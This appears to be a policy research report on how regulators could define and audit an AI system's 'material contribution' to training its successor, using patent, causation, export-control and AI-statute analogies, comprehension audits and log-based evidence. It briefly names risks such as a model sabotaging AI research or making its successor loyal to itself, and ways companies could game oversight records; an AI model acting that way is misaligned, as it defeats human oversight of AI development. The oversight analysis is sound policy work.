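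Courts also presume that a granted patent names the right inventors. Finnegan notes that anyone who disagrees must prove the error by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it is highly probable, not just more likely than not. *Brown v. Barbacid*, a 2002 Federal Circuit ruling, explains that in contests over who had invented something first, the lower "more likely than not" standard applied to someone who filed before a rival's patent issued, and the higher one to someone who filed afterwards. A regulator reviewing Model B before its release has not yet granted the company anything, which favours the lower standard. A presumption in the company's favour also fits badly, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

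Judges weigh the evidence as a whole under a "rule of reason". The Federal Circuit explained in the trocar case that corroboration can include an inventor's notes from the time, other people's testimony and the circumstances of the work. Laboratory notebooks are the classic example. In *Hybritech v. Monoclonal Antibodies* (1986), a start-up had to show when it had developed a medical test that traps a substance between two antibodies. Its records were sparse, but two of a scientist's numbered notebooks described successful tests in August, September and October 1979. The court accepted the notebooks, even though colleagues had not signed some of them as witnesses until months after the entries.

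Documents are much weaker evidence if only the inventor's word connects them to the invention. In *Apator v. Kamstrup* (2018), the inventor produced old emails and several drawings. The emails mentioned attachments without naming them, and only his declaration identified the drawings as those attachments. According to Finnegan, the court found this insufficient because corroboration must not depend solely on the inventor. Dates also need independent evidence. In 2019, the Federal Circuit considered photos and sketches of a children's play yard from two inventors who had blanked out the dates in their declaration. The court found no independent evidence of when they conceived it, and Winston & Strawn's *Inventor testimony alone not sufficient to show invention date* points out that metadata from other exhibits was not in the record.

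Corroboration cannot replace credible testimony either. Fish & Richardson's *A putative inventor must first provide credible testimony* describes a 2014 case in which Wilkins claimed a share in a General Electric patent. The trial judge did not believe him, so he had no credible testimony to corroborate. This order of proof would not work for Model A, which cannot testify. A regulator would have to reconstruct its contribution from documents and the accounts of people who may want to play it down.

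### Commits, prompts and experiment trackers

AI companies can keep far more detailed records than Hybritech did. Programmers save each change to shared code as a commit, with an author's name, a time and a short message. An AI agent's logs can preserve people's prompts, the agent's replies and the commands it ran. An experiment tracker stores the settings and results of each training run. A regulator could use these records to answer different questions about the change that cut Model B's training compute by 15%.

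| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether an engineer asked for any saving or described a particular change | Where the engineer got the idea |
| Agent log | When Model A first produced a complete description of the change | Whether someone had the same idea earlier but never wrote it down |
| Experiment tracker | How much compute the change saved, and in which tests | Who thought of the change |
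| Commit history | Who added the change to the training program, and when | Who devised it |
| Review comments | What colleagues asked before approving it | What a reviewer who wrote nothing understood |

The commit history could easily mislead, because if an engineer copies Model A's change into the training program, the commit may carry only the engineer's name. In the trocar case, too, the person who put the idea on paper was not necessarily the one who thought of it. Everyone agreed that Choi had drawn the sketches, but Yoon said they merely illustrated what he had told Choi. The trial judge had to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as that Yoon needed someone who knew electronics and that he never paid Choi. A log of their conversations might have settled the matter quickly.

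Good records can also help an engineer prove that the idea was theirs. IPWatchdog (2017) describes *NFC Technology v. Matal*, in which an outside company made the chip for an inventor named Charrat. The company's work could count as Charrat's if he had already conceived the invention, so the court asked whether the evidence showed that he had. It found that his documents adequately supported his testimony. A detailed specification dated before Model A wrote any code could support an engineer's claim in the same way.

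*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests using logs to measure how people work with agents. A company could track how concrete people's specifications were, how often they questioned or redirected an agent, and how long they spent inspecting its output. The first measure bears directly on who supplied an idea. But most of the measures are untested, and a long, detailed prompt may repeat what Model A suggested earlier. A regulator would need the whole log to notice this, because a company could select the prompts that made its engineers look most inventive.

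Records can also be falsified. Yoon tried to prove his case with a drawing dated July 1973, but the trial judge found that it had originally shown a device from a different patent. Digital records can be falsified too. In Git, the most widely used system for tracking code, anyone making a commit can set its author and date by hand. But Git also gives every commit an identifier calculated from its contents and the previous commit's identifier. If someone alters an old commit, every later identifier changes, and anyone with an earlier copy can detect the alteration. A company with the only copy could rewrite the entire history. It could prevent suspicion by sending its latest identifier to an outsider every day, which would not reveal any code. The same identifiers could tie an agent log to an exact version of the program, the kind of link that Apator's emails lacked.

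### Traces of AI in open-source code

Public code shows that the usual marks of AI authorship are unreliable. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories that 224 organisations published on GitHub. They included every public repository from 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects from 45 broader organisations, such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Their unit of analysis was the pull request, a set of changes that a contributor proposes to merge into the shared code.

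The researchers looked for three traces of AI. Some tools add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to a commit. Some agents submit pull requests from their own accounts. Others work on a branch, a separate line of development, whose name starts with a known prefix such as "codex/". In early 2024 they found no traces. They found them in 3.0% of the pull requests submitted in the last quarter of 2025, and in 16.8% of those submitted in the second quarter of 2026. The pull requests with traces contained 22.5% of the lines submitted in the second quarter of 2026.

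These shares are minimums for the repositories in the study. OpenAI's command-line version of Codex leaves no trackable mark by default, and neither do many tools that suggest code as a person types. Combining several commits into one during a merge can also erase the marks. The shares are not necessarily minimums for open-source AI projects in general, because the researchers excluded organisations with almost no visible AI use. They wanted to leave out organisations whose tools or policies hid AI use, but some of those they excluded may really have used very little. A mark also doesn't show how much the AI system did, since a tool that fixed one line can leave the same mark as one that wrote the whole program.

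Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line over the same period. In early 2024, they wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines on ordinary pull requests that a human had reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 on those with no trace of AI and 1.44 on those with one. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention, but much of the fall comes from longer changes. Their totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without an AI trace grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. The effect of AI is also hard to isolate, because AI systems probably wrote some of the code that carried no trace.

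The share of pull requests that got any human review barely changed for most contributors, staying near 80% where there was no trace of AI. It fell much further for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged work in early 2024 but a fifth in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the June 2026 share was 44%, so most of the drop seems to come from newer or less regularly active ones. The researchers chose these accounts for their volume and did not check how much of their work came from AI.

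A company's internal logs could be far more complete than these public traces. A regulator who relied on the marks in the code would give an advantage to any company that switched them off.

### Comprehension audits

Even a complete log may not show whether anyone understood the work. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain a piece of AI R&D to independent examiners without AI help. They start from the Beijing red line on self-improving AI and argue that human approval means nothing if the approver does not understand the work.

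The auditors choose a "contribution", a meaningful unit of work such as a new dataset or a change to the training method. It can include hundreds of commits or agent runs, so a company could not avoid an audit by splitting a project into small pieces. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result must answer for all of it, even the parts AI did.

The auditors study the code, results and history without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For perhaps ninety minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Staff may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. Staff must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. Different people may answer different questions, as long as at least one of them understands each important aspect of the contribution.

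One of the proposal's fictional examples shows why follow-up questions matter. A team lead gives a good account of a system that trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. An auditor asks what happens if a run stops early. The lead says the system would exclude it, but the code replaces its missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The system could promote a version from an unfinished run, and nobody at the meeting knows whether it has. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request and the automated checks had passed.

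| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every important aspect | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The team has a gap in a less critical part, or lost knowledge when someone left | The responsible manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | The team has a significant gap in an important part | The company pauses the release of systems that depend on the work, including for internal use, until auditors verify a fix |

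After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. The company could not discipline individuals for a failure, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they did not know.

The staff who adopted Model A's compute-saving change would be a difficult case. Nobody has to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field already understands, but under the grading rules, staff should explain why their software works. The result could depend on whether the auditors treated the unexplained saving as a fact about neural networks or as a gap in the staff's knowledge of their own program.

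Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, nine audits give a chance of

1 − 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.92

and 17 audits give 99%. At a failure rate of 5%, it takes 45 audits to reach 90%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that an audit never misses one. If audits caught only 60% of the teams that should fail, a true rate of 25% would look like 15%, and a 90% chance would take 15 audits instead of nine.

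Random audits would work well for the problem that concerns Bodkin and colleagues, a general loss of understanding across a company, but they are a poor way to find a single dangerous change. If one of Model A's 400 small improvements had a serious flaw, nine random audits would have about a 2% chance of including it. Auditors could improve the odds by also choosing contributions that look risky, such as those from a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have declined.

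### Cost and cramming

No laboratory had tried a comprehension audit when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026. They suggest a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, with no binding consequences. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. A large AI company could easily fund this, but the auditors would need to be as expert as the researchers they question, and few independent organisations have such people.

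A pilot might also be hard to interpret. If no team showed any gaps, the staff might understand their work very well or the audits might be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the pilot could not tell which. It could at least show whether auditors agree. The researchers want two auditors, grading separately, to give the same rating at least 90% of the time.

To discourage staff from cramming before the meeting, the proposal relies on short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and the absence of punishment. Short notice may be weaker protection than it seems, because engineers could have Model A explain the whole contribution in an evening and then quiz them on it. A better safeguard, already in the auditors' instructions, is to look for notes and decisions from when the team approved the work. These records would make the audit much more convincing, as corroboration does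 for an inventor's testimony.

### Understanding an idea and having it first

Bodkin and colleagues' audit resembles patent law's test for conception, though they do not make the comparison themselves. Both depend on whether a person held a definite idea at a particular time, and in neither is knowledge acquired later a substitute. An auditor may find that an engineer learned how a change works only after approving it, much as a court may find that an inventor's idea was still unsettled on the claimed date.

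The two tests can still give opposite answers. An engineer who reads Model A's full description of a new training method, asks good questions about it and approves it could pass the audit without having contributed any part of the idea. A researcher who works out a method in full but leaves all the programming to Model A could be the method's sole inventor and still fail the audit, because he cannot explain how the code handles an interrupted run.

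In the trocar case, understanding did help to show where an idea came from. An expert testified that some of the sketches contained concepts only an electrical engineer or technician would understand, which made it more likely that they came from Choi than from Yoon, a doctor. That reasoning is much weaker when one contributor is an AI system that can teach an engineer everything about its own proposal. But if nobody on the staff can explain a change, probably nobody there thought of it, unless whoever did has left or forgotten. A failed audit would therefore be some evidence that the idea came from Model A, while a pass would not show whose idea it was.

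## Which other legal tests of contribution fit AI development better?

Patent and copyright law measure contribution to reward people. Courts and regulators also measure it to hold someone liable for harm or to restrict what companies may do. The tests they use for those purposes don't require a mind or an original idea, so they can count routine work such as grading answers. But some of them cover far too much, and others measure something only loosely related to an AI system's influence.

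### Dust from two kinds of machine

British courts have used the phrase "material contribution" for decades in cases about injury and disease. In *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords considered the claim of a man who had worked in a steel foundry for eight years and developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from inhaling silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the employer was not at fault for letting it escape because nobody then knew how to capture it. The rest came from swing grinders, whose extraction pipes the employer had allowed to clog, in breach of a safety regulation.

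One judge in the Scottish appeal court would have ruled for the employer because the hammers were the more probable source of the disease. The Lords thought he had asked the wrong question, and the worker kept his £2,000 in damages. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some British territories, explained why the question was wrong in *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016). Lord Reid had read the medical evidence as showing that all the dust together caused the disease, so the worker only had to prove that the grinders' dust had contributed materially. Lord Reid set the minimum very low, treating any contribution as material unless it was too trivial for the law to notice.

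A court using this test decides whether one source added more than a trivial amount to the process that produced the result. Model A's grading would easily qualify, though it would probably fail the test for joint inventorship. Each score changes Model B only slightly, but the Lords considered the grinders' dust as a whole rather than particle by particle. A regulator could likewise consider 400 small improvements from Model A together.

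### Would Model B exist without Model A?

Courts more often use the but-for test, under which a wrong caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. This test can give odd results when many small causes add up. Suppose 400 changes each make training 0.2% more efficient, and together they make it 2.2 times as efficient. Removing any one change still leaves training more than twice as efficient, so no single change is a but-for cause of the doubling. But if Model A found 200 of the changes and engineers found the rest, Model A's changes as a group are a but-for cause, because training would be only about 1.5 times as efficient without them.

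The test also requires guessing what people would otherwise have done. Without Model A, the engineers might have found the same changes by hand a year later. Model A would then be a but-for cause of Model B's release date but not of its existence.

AI developers can sometimes replace this guess with an experiment. They can train two small models, one with Model A's practice problems and one without, and compare the results. But repeating a full-size training run for every contribution would cost too much, and results from small models might not hold at full size. The effects of contributions measured separately also may not sum to their combined effect, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

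### Causes that build up and causes that compete

Contributions can be material even if they come one after another. Kamal Williams went to hospital in Bermuda in 2011 with appendicitis. The staff negligently delayed a scan, so his operation began at least two hours and twenty minutes late. His appendix ruptured, and an infection that built up over about six hours damaged his heart and lungs. The trial judge was not persuaded that prompt surgery would probably have prevented the damage. The Privy Council still held the hospital responsible because the delay had materially contributed to one continuous process, even though the infection had begun before the delay.

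The Privy Council also noted that later events can overtake an earlier one. This would help a regulator assess a chain of models. Model A has arguably contributed to Model C if the company trains Model C with a method that Model A devised. But if the company has since replaced the method, that contribution may have become too small to matter.

The test works only when causes build on each other. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby developed an eye condition. Excess oxygen can cause that condition, but so can several other things. The claim failed because the hospital had only added one more possible cause. Suppose Model B flatters its users. If Model A's grading and some human-written examples each added to the flattery, Model A contributed materially. But if either could have caused all of it and nobody can tell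 which did, a claim against Model A's supplier would fail for the same reason.

Even when a cause has a cumulative effect, its contribution may be impossible to measure. In *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), Holmes developed Parkinson's disease after working with an industrial solvent. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a commentary in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, quotes an illustration from the judgment in which a person has 100 units of a certain type of nerve cell and losing 70 of them causes the disease. If the solvent destroyed 35 units, a court could readily find a material contribution, but it might not if the solvent destroyed only one. Nobody knew whether the figure for Holmes was zero, 70 or something in between, and he lost. Similarly, logs could show how many training examples Model A wrote, but not how much of a particular ability Model B gained from them.

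Judges also disagree about whether material contribution is an exception to the but-for test. The Court of Appeal treated it as one in *Holmes*, whereas the Privy Council had explained an earlier hospital case without departing from but-for causation. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) calls it only a partial exception, because a claimant must still prove "generic causation", which in a case like Holmes's means showing that the solvent can cause the disease at all.

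Material contribution fails as a trigger for restrictions mainly because it excludes almost nothing. It would cover about as much as "facilitate" does in the House monitoring bill. It can also lead to heavy liability. One judge in *Holmes* said that someone who materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. If Model B caused such an injury, Model A's supplier could owe the full damages because Model A had graded some of Model B's answers.

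### A percentage of the value

Export control law uses a numerical threshold. American law restricts the export of certain goods, software and technology, and some restrictions also cover products made abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, a foreign-made product is generally covered if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for products going to a few countries that the United States embargoes or considers supporters of terrorism. A $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts would therefore be covered only if it was going to one of those countries. The exporter must calculate the percentage and keep a record of the method.

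A regulator could set a similar limit on the share of Model B's value that came from Model A. If Model A wrote two million practice problems and everything else that went into Model B cost $200 million, whether Model B exceeded the limit would depend on how the company priced the problems.

| Price per problem | Total value of the problems | Share of Model B's value | Over 10%? | Over 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
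| 10 cents, the cost of running Model A | $200,000 | 0.1% | No | No |
| $30, one estimate of a human writer's fee | $60 million | 23% | Yes | No |
| $40, a higher estimate of the fee | $80 million | 29% | Yes | Yes |

The practice problems are identical in every row. Machine parts usually have a market price, but training examples that a company makes for its own use don't. If the company valued them by the cost of running Model A, the model's measured share would shrink as it became cheaper to run, even if it took over more of the work. A value test fails mainly because price is a poor measure of influence. The change that cut training compute by 15% might be one line of code that cost almost nothing to produce.

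American officials have removed the minimum for some technologies. Foreign encryption technology is covered if it includes any controlled American encryption technology. Certain gas-turbine technology is covered if someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted" or otherwise mixed it with their own. A rule on AI development with that wording would cover anyone who had ever asked Model A a question about training. It would also cover an engineer who learned a training method from Model A and then wrote all the code herself, even though copyright law would treat her as the sole author.

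### Products of a controlled technology

Another export rule depends on how a product was made, so it can cover a product with no American parts. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) cover a foreign item if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. They also cover a foreign item made by a factory, or a major component of a factory, that is itself such a direct product. BIS defines a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology or software. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

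Applied to AI development, this rule would give Model A's training code much more weight than patent law does. The training program is the immediate product of Model A, and it produces Model B much as a factory produces goods. Model B would be covered even if engineers had specified every function of the program. Model A's grading could also count, by analogy with testing equipment. The rule would reach Model B through the training program, but it would not cover Model C unless the company still used Model A's program or the regulator had also listed Model B as a controlled technology.

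The rule's main failure for this purpose is that it is all or nothing. Model B is covered whether Model A wrote 80% of the training program or one essential file. Export law softens this in two ways. It counts only specified technologies, and whether a covered product needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. A regulator that copied only the broad definition would lose both limits. It would also have to decide which AI systems to list, and update the list with each new generation of systems.

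The export rules generally exempt published software. If a rule on AI development copied this exemption, a company could avoid the rule entirely by using a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Distillation in New York

New York briefly had a rule that explicitly linked one AI model to another. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered very large models and some smaller ones made from them by "knowledge distillation". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if the compute used to make it cost more than $5 million. Other models counted only if their compute cost more than $100 million and they used more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

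The New York State Legislature defined knowledge distillation as any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. The definition set no minimum for how much of the training data had to come from the larger model, so a few examples might have been enough to meet it.

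The definition describes a large model passing its abilities to a smaller one. It would probably not have covered the 30% of Model B's post-training examples that Model A wrote, because a company builds a new model to be better than the old one, and the new model is often larger too. It would not have covered Model A's grading either, since learning from scores on one's own answers is reinforcement learning, not supervised learning. The definition's main failure is the direction of transfer it describes, since recursive self-improvement mostly runs from a weaker model to a stronger one.

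The definition never took effect. Hochul had signed the law on condition that legislators amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the distillation rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also concludes that models are no longer covered just because they are distilled, although a distilled model that used enough compute of its own would still qualify.

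The replacement keeps a different link between models, based on cumulative training compute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to a "preceding foundation model". Suppose Model A took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the company trained the same weights for another 3 × 10²⁵ operations to produce Model B, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and Model B would be covered. If the company instead trained Model B from scratch with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, using Model A's answers as examples, Model B would probably not be covered. Model A's training compute would not count towards the total, however much Model B learned from those answers.

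Like California's S.B. 53, the amended law also uses the phrase "materially contribute", but applies it to harm. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The legislators did not define the phrase. If an American court read it as Lord Reid did, few developers could rely on the exclusion. The original version used "substantial factor", which sounds like a higher threshold, for cases where another person's actions came between the developer and the harm.

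Distillation still matters in American policy, largely because of competitors. IFP wants federal agencies and Congress to help companies counter "adversarial distillation", in which outsiders train models on an American model's outputs without permission. A definition of distillation written for that purpose could cover only unauthorized training, which would exclude a company that trains Model B on its own Model A.

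### One third of the original compute

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies another company's model may become the legal provider of the modified version and take on a provider's duties. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold at a modification that uses one third of the original model's training compute. Garcia and Tursman, in a handbook on legal definitions of AI, describe training-compute thresholds in EU law as a way to capture particular large AI companies. The one-third test instead divides responsibility between the original developer and a later one.

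Compute is easier to verify than the value of an idea, but a compute test can exempt a company simply because training became more efficient. Suppose an outside company obtains a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and plans a modification that needs 2.2 × 10²⁵. That is 37% of the original, so the company would become a provider. If Model A then finds the change that cuts training compute by 15%, the modification needs only 1.87 × 10²⁵ operations, or 31%, and the company falls below the threshold. The company then avoids a provider's duties because an AI system helped build the modified model, even though that model may be just as capable.

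The test fails as a measure of AI contribution mainly because it covers only changes to an existing model's weights. A company could train Model B from scratch and use Model A for all the code, examples and grading, and the test would not apply because Model A was never modified. The test would also add little when one company built both models, since that company would already be the provider of each.

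### Reserving compute for other work

A law can also limit AI-assisted development without measuring contribution. Garcia and Tursman suggest that when a definition is hard to write, lawmakers should consider whether the law needs it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published several proposals for limits of this kind in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues wrote the proposals in about a week and call them tentative.

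One proposal would require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check the figures. Because safety research is hard to distinguish from other AI research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company could still use its safety compute to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. The safety requirement would start at about 5% while regulators learned how much to make public.

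The 70% rule is probably easier to check than the proposed California cap on compute for recursive self-improvement, because auditors mainly have to confirm that outside customers are real. But a customer could use Model A to write practice problems and then sell them to the company to train Model B. Lifland and colleagues would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

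Compute shares are a poor measure of ideas. Model A needs very little compute to propose 200 research ideas, so the rule would hardly limit its proposals, although it would limit how many the company could test. If one of the ideas made training much more efficient, the remaining 5% would produce more progress than before. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that most of the extra time gained from a fixed percentage would come while models were still relatively weak, when a slowdown matters less.

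Ideally, rules would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require companies to keep that danger below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would avoid treating changes as dangerous just because they are inventive, but it would depend heavily on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

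### Allowing only older models

Lifland and colleagues also propose an age rule, under which companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI R&D only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That wait is much longer than Anthropic's own 14 days or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed. If Model A finished training on 1 March, the company could not use it to help build Model B until 1 December. The same date would apply to all six of Model A's contributions, so nobody would have to decide whether its compute-saving change was an invention or how much its practice problems were worth.

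A delay would also probably let the public use a new model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society time to respond. The delay would postpone the point at which a model was capable enough to sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself. The rule would have more effect if progress was fast. If models improved slowly, a nine-month-old model would be almost as useful as a new one, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid would have less reason to object.

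But the rule would not limit how much an older model could do. Once Model A was nine months old, the company could let it run the whole project without human direction. The company might also update Model A every month with a little more training, and regulators would have to decide whether each update restarted the nine months. If it did, a small safety fix could make a useful model unavailable for most of a year. If it didn't, the company could add major new abilities to a model that still counted as old.

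The main problem is that auditors would still have to recognise AI R&D. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some practice. They would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too complex or too easy to exploit. Model A's work on the training run would be hard to classify. Watching the run for signs of dangerous behaviour might qualify as monitoring, while restarting failed jobs would help to build Model B, and one program could do both using the same logs.

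The word "assist" is also a problem because it is about as broad as "facilitate" but would trigger a ban instead of a disclosure. An engineer who asked a two-month-old Model A to explain an error message in the training code would break the same rule as one who asked it to redesign the whole training method.

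## How could a regulator write and apply a definition?

To define a material AI contribution, a regulator must decide what to judge, which kinds of work to count, how much is enough, what evidence to require, who bears the burden of proof and what to exempt. These choices depend on one another. For instance, a low threshold needs wide exemptions, and a threshold that relies on internal records works only if companies have to keep them.

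### The unit and the kinds of work

A regulator could group everything an AI system did for a single purpose that ended up in the model or its training process, and count it as one contribution. Two million practice problems would count as one contribution, and so would three months of restarting failed jobs. The regulator should write the grouping rule itself and keep a running total for each model so that small improvements still count.

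Definitions differ widely in which work they count. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, IFP, 2026) defines automated AI R&D as any use of AI to accelerate the work, and fully automated AI R&D as a process that AI systems run from start to finish. A regulator could take a middle position and count only work that can change the model's weights. That would include training code, examples, grades and training methods, but not meeting notes. Monitoring is a borderline case. A system that only restarted jobs would fall outside the rule, but one that also lowered the learning rate after each failure would be covered, because that changes the weights.

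A rule would have to name the decisions that change no weights directly but still matter more than most code, such as when to start a large training run or how to divide compute between teams. For each one, Chan and colleagues suggest asking whether an AI system supplied the options people chose from, and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. Staff can answer those questions more reliably than they can estimate an AI system's share of a decision.

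### Setting the threshold

A regulator can define a threshold in words or as a number. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a June 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, uses words. It refers to evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" work on advanced AI systems. A court could apply "materially" to methods nobody has invented yet, but a company could not tell in advance whether a 3% speed-up was material. The words "when unprompted" could also exclude much of Model A's work on Model B, because staff asked for nearly all of it.

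Numerical thresholds are clearer but go out of date. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department official would review that figure at least every two years, considering advances in efficiency, but could only raise it. If AI systems keep finding ways to train strong models on less compute, a regulator may need to lower it. A regulator that set a numerical threshold for AI contributions would need to review it more often and have the power to raise or lower it.

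### Evidence and the burden of proof

Companies would struggle to prove what share of the credit belongs to an AI system. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), an article on copyright, patents and liability, argues that nobody can observe these shares, so parties would argue in court over stand-ins such as edit counts and logs. A regulator could instead ask for narrower facts. Fist and colleagues list several, including how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI systems compared with those designed by people. For code, Chan and colleagues point to a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

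The burden of proof could depend on how well the company kept its records. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* proposes a legal presumption that would apply only if applicants identified the person who started and directed the work, kept prompt and edit logs, disclosed which model versions they used, and certified that a human reviewed and approved the result. A regulator could adapt this by requiring officials to show that Model A's work met the threshold if the company had complete logs, and requiring the company to show that the work did not if logs were missing. The certificate would add little, because staff could truthfully certify that they had reviewed and approved the compute-saving change even if they did not understand it.

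Who should carry the burden of proof also depends on what the regulator wants to do. A company that asks for permission to proceed can fairly carry it, because the company holds the evidence, but an official who wants to fine a company for a past breach should have to prove the breach.

### Exemptions

The easiest way to exempt trivial help is by the size of the developer. Many duties in the US House bill apply only to developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A similar threshold would exempt a student who uses a coding assistant. For large companies, a regulator could exempt certain kinds of work, such as looking up documentation or correcting spelling in comments. It should not exempt edits just because they are small, since changing one number can ruin a training run.

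An exemption for research is riskier because AI development is itself research. The EU's AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines whether a company could use this exclusion for models it trains specifically to automate AI R&D. The Act treats research aimed at a product differently, but its wording is open to dispute. For example, a company might build a general-purpose model into a system made only for research, then claim that the system is exempt even though the model is not.

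Safety research deserves some protection, since delaying it could increase risk. But a method that makes Model B follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product. Lifland and colleagues describe one way to handle this overlap, in which auditors would confirm that work was safety research and estimate how much the results would improve the company's main models. A simpler option would be to exempt safety research from restrictions but still require companies to report it.

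### Four triggers applied to Model B

The following triggers are illustrations, not existing law:

- **Any use:** an AI system did any of the work.
- **Level 4:** the work rates 4 or above on Epoch AI's scale, so people mainly supervised and approved it.
- **10% gain:** the work produced a measured gain of at least 10% that the company would lose without it.
- **No explanation:** no responsible person can explain the contribution, as in a failed comprehension audit.

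| Model A's contribution | Any use | Level 4 | 10% gain | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Yes | Borderline | Probably not, as engineers could write equivalent code more slowly | No, if the engineers know the code |
| Post-training examples | Yes | Yes | Unknown without a comparison run | Possibly, if staff know only the plan and a small sample |
| Grading | Yes | Yes | Unknown without a comparison run | Possibly, if the scores contain a bias nobody has noticed |
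| Compute-saving change | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 18% | Yes |
| Research ideas | Yes | No | Only if the tested idea worked that well | No |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Probably not, as night staff could restart the jobs | No |

The 18% comes from the compute saving. Each training run now needs 85% of the compute it used to, so the same budget buys

1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18

times as much training. The rule would have to specify which of these figures counts. A saving of 9.5% is below a 10% threshold, but it buys 10.5% more training, which is above it.

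The any-use trigger covers every use of AI, including grading, which a company might otherwise forget to mention. It doesn't separate important uses from minor ones, so a company could hide the compute-saving change in a list of several hundred minor uses. A company could also buy training examples from a contractor without asking whether an AI system wrote them. The regulator could require separate entries for each type of work and make suppliers disclose their own use of AI.

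The level-4 trigger catches work that people direct only loosely. It misses the research ideas, although one good idea could matter more than all the monitoring. An engineer could avoid the trigger by splitting one broad request into ten small ones to make the work look closely directed. Adding a person to approve each step would have a similar effect, and Chan and colleagues warn that human approval can be perfunctory. Independent raters with complete logs could detect some of this, but their judgements would still be subjective.

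The 10% trigger is the only one that measures how much the work improved training. It works best when the company can compare training with and without the work, as it can by removing the compute-saving change. The training code allows no such comparison, because removing it would leave no training program. The trigger can also give odd results for monitoring. If job failures would otherwise leave the computers idle 10% of the time and Model A cuts that to 1%, the company gets 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 times as much training. Restarting failed jobs would then meet the threshold unless the company could show that night staff would have done it just as well.

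Companies could also game the measurement. If Model A found the 15% saving in two equal steps, each would allow only about 8.5% more training, and neither would meet the threshold without a running total. Or a company could measure a change on a small model, report a gain of 6%, and get far more from it in the full run, because gains can grow with scale. Chan and colleagues cite the finding that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The trigger also misses harmful changes that bring no gain, such as one that switches off the filter for dangerous virus instructions.

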